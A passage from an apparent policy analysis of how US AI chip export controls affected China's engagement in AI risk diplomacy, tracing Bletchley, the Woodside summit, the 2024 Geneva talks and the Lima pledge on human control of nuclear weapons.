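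The Biden administration also timed the rule around the summit. It hoped Xi would come to San Francisco in November for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Freifeld and Alper's sources said officials thought a rule published just before the meeting might keep him away. Anything not ready by early October would probably wait until after the meeting. BIS missed that target by a week or two and published the rule anyway.

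American officials thus shared part of the reasoning behind the hardening claim, since they thought a badly timed rule could prevent a meeting. Because they were careful about timing, Beijing had several weeks' notice of the rule and then another four weeks before the summit. Its willingness to meet is therefore not good evidence of how it would have reacted to a sudden rule in the week of the summit.

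### Xi's initiative

On 18 October the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the new controls "improper", asked Washington to lift them and promised to take "all necessary measures", Fortune reported. On the same day Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, resembles what Western governments were proposing at the time. Beijing called for risk-based testing, AI that always stays under human control, and cooperation against misuse by terrorists. It also claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposed "disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The state newspaper Global Times, in *China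 launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contrasted the initiative with what it called a US blockade and mentioned the rule from the day before.

The complaint in the initiative was older than the rule, although the timing makes the initiative look like a reply. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang traces the complaint to a position paper that China submitted in Geneva in November 2022, which condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony. In August Xi proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). China is also unlikely to have written the initiative in one day, given its length and its range, from data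 privacy to a future UN institution. The rule probably affected how Chinese newspapers presented the initiative much more than what was in it.

The October 2022 controls are a more likely source of the complaint. The Geneva paper came out within two months of them, and Huang reads the ambassador's remarks as a reference to US chip restrictions. The link is still uncertain, because Washington had already been restricting Chinese technology companies such as Huawei for several years.

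This partly supports the hardening claim. Chinese officials had begun to include objections to technology restrictions in their main statements on AI governance, so Beijing no longer kept the two subjects separate in its diplomacy. But they also endorsed safety testing and human control. If the hardening claim were right, they would have treated the safety proposals themselves with suspicion.

### China at Bletchley Park

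Fifteen days after the US Commerce Department issued the new chip rule, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, north of London. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared a stage on the opening day with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary.

China then signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the United States and 27 other participants. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and they promised to cooperate on identifying such dangers. This counts as a shared statement on the scale of engagement, but it required little of Beijing. The declaration contains no limit on AI development, and it lets countries classify risks according to "national circumstances",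 which is close to the position China had taken in its 2022 paper.

Chinese officials brought up chips at Bletchley only indirectly. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall and Gordon (2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*) that he took this as an allusion to the controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models. Xinhua, the state news agency, emphasised the delegation's call for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI (*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*).

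The British government had announced China's invitation on 19 September, four weeks before the chip rule. The Independent quoted the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, as arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI power. Two days before the announcement, the state-owned China Daily had objected to leaving China out of any part of the event, in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Beijing evidently already wanted to attend before it saw the new chip thresholds.

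China's acceptance was not confirmed until 26 October, nine days after the rule, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Beijing could therefore still have protested by staying away or sending someone more junior. It did neither, which is some evidence against the hardening claim, although a boycott would have punished Britain for an American decision and left others to write the declaration. China also stayed even though its hosts treated it awkwardly at times. Wu attended closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), but nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The South China Morning Post noted that the hosts did not invite the Chinese officials to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

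### The agreement at Woodside

The two governments described their Woodside agreement differently. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) describes the agreement as "government talks on AI", without mentioning risk or safety, and lists it alongside a working group on drugs. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan called the Chinese version vaguer and pointed out that neither side had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

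Both accounts show only that Beijing promised to meet, so it should get credit for no more than that in November 2023. It kept the promise in Geneva the following May.

Xi raised the chip controls at the same meeting. According to the Chinese readout, he told Biden that US export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests and that stifling its technological progress was a form of containment, and he asked for steps to lift the sanctions. According to the American readout, Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Neither readout describes the AI talks as conditional on relief from the controls, and Xi agreed to the talks without getting the chip concession he had asked for. If the two issues were linked in private, the link had no visible effect on the outcome.

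### When officials planned each step

| Step | Date in 2023 | Earlier preparation | Could the October 2023 rule have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October | The same complaints appear in Chinese statements from November 2022 and July 2023 | Not the substance, though it affected the publicity |
| China attends and signs at Bletchley | 1–2 November | Public invitation on 19 September, after China's state press had demanded full participation | Very unlikely |
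| Xi meets Biden at Woodside | 15 November | Eight months of visits and meetings between senior officials | No |
| Agreement on AI talks | 15 November | Little public trace before the summit | Possible, but no direct evidence |

Only the agreement on AI talks could plausibly have been a response to the rule. When a reporter asked on 9 November whether AI would come up, a White House official said only that it was possible. Negotiators may have settled the point late, or the official may have been saving an announcement for the summit. The pressure claim would be stronger if Beijing had resisted AI talks until mid-October and then changed its mind, but no public evidence shows that it did.

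### Other explanations for the agreement

The wider thaw explains the agreement at least as well. In the eight months before Woodside, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, three times, and the US Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce all went to Beijing. Both presidents needed results to announce. Yukon Huang, writing with Sheehan and Isaac Kardon, thought Xi also wanted to improve his standing at home after a disappointing economic recovery. The summit produced agreements on military communication, drugs and passenger flights, and a promise to talk about AI was easy to add.

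Beijing may also have given up little in making some of these concessions. Kardon observes that it has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure and later offered to resume them as if this were a concession, and he saw the same pattern at Woodside. There were no earlier AI talks to resume, but a new channel would have had the same attraction, because it let Xi give Biden something without changing any Chinese policy.

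Beijing also wanted to help write the rules for AI, which explains its behaviour at Bletchley particularly well. China presented its initiative two weeks before the summit and had the text circulated as a UN General Assembly document. It proposed that any future AI institution sit within the UN framework, where developing countries have more weight. These ambitions gave China reason to attend the first AI safety summit whatever Washington did about chips. Formal talks with the United States would also confirm China's position as one of the two leading AI powers.

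Drexel made an early version of the pressure claim in the same interview, suggesting that Chinese leaders might push for international safety rules if export restrictions convinced them that they could not keep up. There is little sign that they had reached that conclusion in 2023. Chinese companies were investing heavily in catching up with ChatGPT, and Beijing's initiative asked for open-source AI and equal access to the technology. A government that had given up on catching up would more likely have asked for limits on the leading country. Drexel doubted that the two countries would cooperate, and said that Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China.

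Sullivan's recollections also fit poorly with the idea that pressure made Beijing agree to talk. He told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* in May 2026, that Xi and Wang Yi seemed in private to understand that AI required some form of cooperation. He believed they "had a conviction on that and authorized it", but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Sullivan helped arrange the talks and has an interest in presenting them as worthwhile, which is a reason to discount his account of the Chinese leaders' conviction. His remark about their lack of urgency is easier to trust, because it makes the agreement look less impressive. If they had feared that chip controls would soon leave them far behind, they would probably have been in more of a hurry.

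Beijing agreed to meet despite two rounds of chip controls, which rules out the strongest form of the hardening claim, that tighter controls lead China to refuse AI risk talks altogether. To show that the controls helped, a supporter of the pressure claim would need evidence that Chinese officials saw the talks as a way to ease the controls or to restrain American AI. Xi's complaint at Woodside shows that the controls hurt, but he complained about them as a trade and development problem and did not connect them with AI risk. A milder hardening claim, that controls make Beijing less willing to agree to anything substantial once talks begin, remained untested in November 2023, because the talks had not started and any negotiation over the sentence on nuclear weapons was still at an early stage.

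## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI. It was their first official session on AI risk, and more than two years passed without another. Beijing kept its promise to meet, but Americans who attended say that the Chinese delegation showed little interest in the dangers of advanced AI and soon complained about chip controls. The complaints could mean that the controls had made Beijing less willing to negotiate, or that they hurt enough for Beijing to want a deal. They could also mean very little.

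### What each side came for

Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. BIS had last made a major change to the chip rules about six months earlier, so Beijing was not reacting to a new one. It may have expected more restrictions, because Reuters had reported that Washington planned to protect the American models behind popular chatbots against countries such as China.

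The two governments described the agenda differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) announced talks on "risk and safety". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that the two sides had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which was broad enough to include chips. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* likewise quoted an American official telling reporters to expect a discussion "on our concerns, on their concerns". So the Chinese officials who raised export controls may have annoyed the Americans, but they stayed within the agenda their own ministry had announced.

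Washington asked for little in Geneva. On a press call the Friday before the talks, American officials said they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI systems and explain how the United States was handling them at home. They did not seek a joint statement. They would not say whether they planned to press China on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, although the State Department had been urging Beijing to commit to it.

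The officials also ruled out joint research and any bargaining over technology controls. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes one as saying, "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

Beijing's aims are harder to establish. It said publicly that it wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese representatives also sought to reverse US limits on advanced technology and proposed joint research projects, but it names no source. If this is right, Beijing asked for the two things Washington had publicly refused four days earlier.

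### Who was in the room

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

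The two governments published matching lists of the Chinese bodies that took part:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang Yi directs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

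McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Four of the six Chinese bodies listed as attending deal with technology, industry or the internet, which contradicts this account if it means that only diplomats came. But diplomats may have done the talking. At an event in June 2024, Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post remarked to Chhabra that the leader of the Chinese delegation was not the person who ran AI policy, and Chhabra did not dispute it. Neither government named the rest of its delegation, and a technical ministry can send someone from its international office who knows little about AI models. The heads of the American delegation were also policy officials, although the Commerce Department could have supplied experts from its new AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

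Neither side listed its defence ministry as a participant, so the talks were poorly suited to dealing with military AI. China also didn't list its Ministry of Commerce, which had condemned the October 2023 rule and already had a channel with its American counterpart for discussing export controls. Beijing would probably have brought that ministry if it had planned to bargain over chips. Its absence is only weak evidence, however, because Beijing might have wanted only to find out whether Washington would consider a trade.

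Beijing clearly reached the level of meeting on the scale of engagement. It also went part of the way to the next level, since both governments say they exchanged views on risks and Beijing sent officials from technical ministries. Nothing public shows that those officials discussed specific dangers in any depth.

### The two readouts

The day after the meeting, the White House issued a short statement summarizing the talks, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department posted its own summary on WeChat. The Chinese government later carried an official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

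| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout, official English version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | A meeting on "artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety" | The "first meeting" of an "inter-governmental dialogue" on AI |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What the two sides discussed | Their approaches to "AI safety and risk management" | Risks, governance measures, and ways to promote AI's development |
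| Global rules | Building "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as the "main channel" |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | China's "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| What comes next | A need to "maintain open lines of communication" | Continued commitment to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

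Both governments wrote about the risks of AI and mentioned sharing its benefits. The White House referred to sustainable development "for developing and developed countries alike", probably because the two were competing for those countries' support. Their disagreement over the United Nations was also about influence. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Compromise on the subject was still possible, though. In March, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI without opposition, after what an American official called hard negotiation with China over the text.

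The White House did not mention China's complaint about chips, and the Chinese ministry did not mention the American complaint about misuse of AI. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, did not explain what misuse the Americans meant. Before the meeting, a US official had told reporters that China's use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Washington's justification for the chip controls is similar.

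The Chinese complaint is vague as well. The newsletter Geopolitechs translates it as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure", which sounds milder than "repression". Neither version mentions chips. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, takes the complaint as a clear reference to export controls. That is very likely correct, but the wording also covers Biden's August 2023 restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI.

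### What the participants remember

Two years later, four people who attended described the meeting to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed, because the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. According to the article, Beijing saw the controls as another attempt to hold China back.

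The record from 2024 contains little evidence of the high hopes. On the press call before the meeting, officials took care to lower expectations. They may have been more hopeful in private, or they may now remember more disappointment than they felt at the time.

There is better evidence that the Chinese side played down the risks, because Chhabra described a similar attitude only six weeks later. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), Chhabra declined to discuss private diplomacy but said Americans sometimes heard that "the West can afford to be worried about risk and safety", while China would concentrate on putting AI to use. Chhabra added that unofficial meetings between experts had shown little overlap in what the two countries saw as the main risks.

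This attitude can be explained without chip controls. Sullivan, whose staff helped lead the American delegation, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, and so found talk of losing control of it abstract and hardly relevant to AI in China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so uninterested, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation may have had tactical reasons for sounding unconcerned.

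Sullivan also explained the distrust more broadly, saying that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations or restrictions" on a capability "as being a trap". This is close to what the hardening claim predicts, and it comes from someone who had dealt with Wang Yi for years. But he was talking about suspicion of any American proposal for limits, whatever the capability. That suspicion probably predates the chip controls, much like the Chinese military's distrust of arms control that McGuire describes. Sullivan's remark doesn't show whether the controls deepened it or gave Chinese officials a convenient example of something they already believed.

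Ryan Hass, who formerly worked on China policy in the US government, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. The different announcements before the meeting support his point about the agenda. Poor preparation would also explain why Beijing put a regional diplomat in charge, if nobody had settled what kind of expert each side should bring. It less convincingly explains the complaint about chips, which Beijing was likely to make at any meeting on AI.

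Almost all first-hand accounts of the talks come from Americans, and most come from former officials of one administration. Chinese scholars who wrote about the talks were more positive. Two weeks after the meeting, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu (2024) described it in *Keeping the genie bottled* as a key step in controlling risks and called for regular dialogue. In 2026 Sun, of Tsinghua University, still described it as "a cautious but meaningful step" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Experts interviewed for Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) said that China was open to cooperation but that US "hegemony" was undermining it.

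Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, gives almost the reverse of McGuire's account. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that Beijing has consistently wanted substantive technical discussion rather than politicised talks. She also advises Washington not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. These scholars publish in outlets close to the state or work at a leading state university, so they have reasons to present Beijing as cooperative, while the American witnesses have reasons to blame Beijing for a disappointing meeting. The two groups agree that chip controls came up but disagree about how much else the Chinese side was prepared to discuss.

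### What ruling out a trade does to each claim

At the June event, Nakashima asked Chhabra whether either side had made or sought concessions. Chhabra answered that Washington would not use the dialogue to bargain over its technology controls. Its purpose, he explained, was to exchange views on risk and keep a channel open in case the two governments needed one. Officials had said the same on the press call, so Beijing could have known before the meeting that the US would not ease the controls in return for any offer on AI risk.

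The refusal ruled out trading looser controls for a promise on AI, so the Geneva talks give no evidence of whether Beijing would have accepted such a trade. McGuire expects pressure to achieve little while the American lead is modest, so the poor results don't count against that version of the pressure claim either.

The refusal had a different effect on the hardening claim. In the inequality used earlier to illustrate the two claims, it sets c, the value to Beijing of any chip concession, at zero. With the invented values used there for the benefit of a deal (10) and the progress Beijing would give up (8), Beijing would then accept only if its suspicion, s, was below 0.2. Even a moderately suspicious government would see nothing to gain from the talks. Beijing still came, which it would not have done if it had been demanding chip concessions as a condition for meeting.

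The Geneva talks also did not test whether Beijing would accept a limit on its own AI development, because there is no evidence that Washington proposed one. American officials had said they were not seeking any particular result.

But Washington did not keep the chip controls entirely separate from AI risk. In Geneva, the American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI. In June, Chhabra defended the controls by arguing that China's army and intelligence services would quickly adopt the most advanced AI and use it against the United States and its allies. The similar language gave Chinese officials some reason for the suspicion described in the hardening claim.

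### Obstacle, bargaining position or ritual

The complaint about chips has at least three possible explanations. If the controls were a real obstacle, and Beijing would not deal seriously with AI risk while they stood, that would support the hardening claim. If the complaint was a bargaining position, the controls hurt enough that Beijing was willing to make concessions to have them eased, which would support at least the first steps of the pressure claim. If it was a ritual statement of the kind Chinese officials make at every meeting with Americans, that would suggest chips mattered little to the talks.

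| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | Beijing refuses to discuss risks or to meet again until Washington relaxes the controls | Attendees say that the Chinese side turned quickly to chips, but in August 2024 Beijing announced that it had agreed to a second round without getting any relief |
| Bargaining position | Chinese officials name the chips or companies they want freed, and say what they would give in return | One report, without a named source, of a request to reverse the limits; no known offer on AI risk |
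| Ritual statement | The same complaint comes up at meetings on other subjects and does not affect what Beijing agrees to | Xi complained at Woodside and Wang Yi in August 2024, and each agreed to AI talks at the same meeting |

The published complaint is best explained as ritual. "Solemn position" is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and the ministry gave the complaint one sentence near the end of its readout. The August meeting between Sullivan and Wang Yi followed the same pattern. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), Wang urged Washington to stop suppressing China in trade, science and technology. He raised this alongside Taiwan and the South China Sea, and the two then agreed on practical steps in several areas.

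The four attendees' recollections are harder to explain as a ritual complaint, which takes a few minutes. They describe a delegation that changed the subject. If the Chinese side spent most of its speaking time on chips, someone in Beijing had decided to use the meeting for that purpose, perhaps to show Washington that the controls had diplomatic consequences or to find out whether its refusal to negotiate was firm. The proposal for joint research, if the Chinese side made it, also looks more like an attempt to gain something than routine protest.

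A bargaining position needs an offer as well as a demand, though, and there is no sign that Beijing offered anything on AI risk. Washington's refusal may explain this, since negotiators who expect to be turned down have little reason to reveal what they would concede. This makes Geneva hard to use as evidence, because Chinese officials might have behaved in much the same way whether they wanted a trade or were only reading out their instructions.

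The two governments' own notes of the meeting could largely settle whether China was bargaining over the chip controls or making a routine complaint. They would show how long the Chinese side spent on chips, whether it raised them before or after the Americans had presented their concerns, and whether the officials from the technical ministries answered questions about risk. Beijing's instructions to the delegation would be even stronger evidence. If Beijing told Yang to make progress on AI risk only in return for relief from the controls, it would be hard to deny that China was bargaining. The complaint was routine if the instructions contained the same paragraph on technology restrictions as those for talks on drugs or climate.

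Present evidence suggests that the controls did not rule out agreement, because Beijing kept agreeing to further steps while they were in force, including a November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The controls may still have made the Geneva discussion worse by taking up time and confirming Chinese suspicions. That would support a mild version of the claim that the controls hardened Beijing's position, but the evidence for this comes from only one side.

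### What became of a second round

Neither readout set a date for another meeting, although the Chinese ministry's reference to a "first meeting" implied there would be more. In early June, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington wanted to continue the dialogue and suggested that the two governments could compare how they align advanced AI with human values, China-US Focus reported.

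Beijing took the clearest public step towards a second round of AI talks. After Sullivan and Wang met on 27 and 28 August, the Chinese ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) does not confirm this and mentions only "progress and next steps" on AI safety and risk, among other Woodside commitments. Without a date, the promise committed Beijing to little. Even so, Sullivan had repeated in the same meeting that Washington would go on restricting advanced technology, and Beijing is unlikely to have volunteered the announcement if chip controls had turned it against talks on AI risk.

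The second round never took place. Biden left office in January 2025, and Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue but found that it "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan has an interest in blaming his successors, but his explanation is plausible, because RSIS had warned within a week of the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. BIS tightened the chip controls again in December 2024, but the Biden administration had only weeks left, and Sullivan does not say that Beijing cancelled anything in response.

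At least some people in China still wanted the talks. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, called for reviving them, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Zhao was not speaking for the government, but his call fits poorly with the idea that Beijing had ruled out further talks. American indifference is enough to explain most of the gap in talks, so the lack of a second round is weak evidence about the effect of the chip controls. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

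## The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US election. They agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, which Sullivan calls their first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security. The chip controls were fully in force at the time, and Xi attacked them at the same meeting.

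### One sentence in two readouts

Both governments published the same key phrase, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden and Xi "affirmed" this need in the White House readout and "stressed" it in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The sentence does not mention AI, though both governments put it in a passage about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

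The readouts differed more on the other AI points than on the pledge itself. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety, and develop military AI prudently. The first Chinese readout omitted all three points. About three and a half hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included them in nearly the American wording. Beijing had evidently accepted the longer passage but was in no hurry to publicize it. On the scale of engagement, Lima counts as a shared statement, one level above any earlier bilateral agreement on AI between the two governments.

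### What the words cover

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars pick up a possible attack, software sorts the signals, and officers assess them and suggest responses. Crews then carry out any order. The pledge covers only the leader's decision, so either country could hand most of the other steps to AI without breaking it. The pledge would be kept even if a warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had eight minutes to respond, because a human would still make the decision.

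The two governments did not define human control either, so it is unclear whether a leader who approves a machine's recommendation without time to check it has exercised control. They arranged no inspections or exchange of information, and they set no limit on AI in conventional weapons or on the development of AI models. Some later descriptions make the pledge sound much broader than it was. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, for example, describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would have covered the whole system and not only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

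Beijing had been offered broader wording before. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends that promise to warning systems and the analysis of their data. Washington put the same clause in the February 2023 version of its declaration on military AI but had removed it by November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the State Department said it did not want the clause to become an obstacle for other governments.

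| Text | What humans must control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French commitment, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Not a party |
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | The same in the February version; nothing on nuclear weapons in the November version | Did not sign |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Did not sign |
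| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |

The Seoul text was produced at an international summit on military AI two months before Lima. It was not legally binding, but China refused to sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media (2024) reported that 60 of the 100 countries present supported the text, and that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to make such a commitment.

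A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan replied that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporter to "fill in the gaps". Beijing may have moved less than it seemed. The Lima wording left out the parts of the Western formula that would have restricted the use of AI in warning, analysis and the transmission of orders, the tasks for which a military would most want to use it.

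### A year of negotiation

American officials had hoped for a pledge of this kind a year earlier. Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to promise not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads. According to Lawfare, the summit did not even set up formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi.

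Lawfare offered several reasons for the failure. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other. Washington had already promised to keep humans in control, so it had nothing new to offer in return. Beijing may also have thought less of the idea because it came from a rival, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation. This explanation does not include chip controls, although BIS had tightened them only four weeks before Woodside. A supporter of the hardening claim could argue that the controls added to the mistrust that reactive devaluation depends on. But other countries also hesitated over the nuclear clause that year, and chip controls cannot explain their hesitation.

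The subject then stayed mostly in the private channel between Sullivan and Wang. American officials publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise and hoped that the Geneva talks might produce an early agreement on it, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). The talks produced no such agreement. At the end of August, Sullivan raised AI risk with Xi in Beijing.

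Cooperation at the United Nations went better. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems that would support development. China was one of 123 co-sponsors. In July the United States backed a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, and China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans for their "positive role". Neither resolution dealt with nuclear weapons or restricted anyone's AI. The exchange was small but successful. Each government supported a resolution the other cared about, and chips were not part of the exchange. Both readouts from Lima mention the co-sponsorship just before the nuclear pledge.

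Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for giving AI control over nuclear weapons. He gives two reasons. Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would show publicly that Beijing and Moscow disagreed. Sullivan led the negotiation and benefits if it looks difficult, but China's refusal in Seoul is independent evidence that it was reluctant. Beijing had also suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

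### Chips at the same meeting

Xi raised technology controls in the opening exchange, while reporters were still in the room. Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China in Lima* (2024) records him as saying, "'Small yard, high fences' is not what a major country should pursue." The phrase was the Biden administration's own name for its policy of tightly restricting a small number of technologies. According to the Chinese account, Xi later added that Washington should not stretch the idea of national security or use it as a pretext to "constrain and contain" others.

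Xi also listed China's right to development as one of four "red lines", alongside Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought this was the first time a Chinese leader had given the list to an American president, and wondered whether Xi was setting ground rules for Trump. The Chinese ministry dates the list to the Bali meeting of November 2022, about five weeks after the first chip controls. If the ministry is right, Beijing had regarded the controls as touching a core interest for two years when it made the nuclear pledge.

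Biden made no concessions on chips. He told Xi that the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against it, and Sullivan told reporters that the outgoing team would urge Trump's to continue the policy. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports both Xi's criticism of the controls and the nuclear pledge, which China had never made before. Neither government's account makes the controls or the pledge conditional on the other. The Chinese ministry listed the AI passage among the meeting's "common understandings", and the technology controls among the disputes on which Xi had made China's position clear.

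### The controls of December 2024 and January 2025

On 2 December, sixteen days after Lima, BIS tightened the controls again. It added about 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Without enough of this memory, the processor is idle much of the time. The October 2023 rule had mainly targeted the processors that Nvidia sold to China, while the new restrictions also made it harder for Chinese companies to build replacements.

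Beijing answered the new US rule the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and defence companies use the first two, and antimony goes into ammunition and batteries. In 2023 Beijing had only required licences for gallium and germanium, whatever the destination, and had not called that retaliation. The ban's timing and single target made it a much more direct response. Chinese retaliation was becoming faster and harsher, but it still took the form of trade measures.

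The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. BIS divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained effectively shut out. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. China already needed licences for such chips, so the main effect on it would have been indirect, because the caps would have made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips or rent computing power through third countries.

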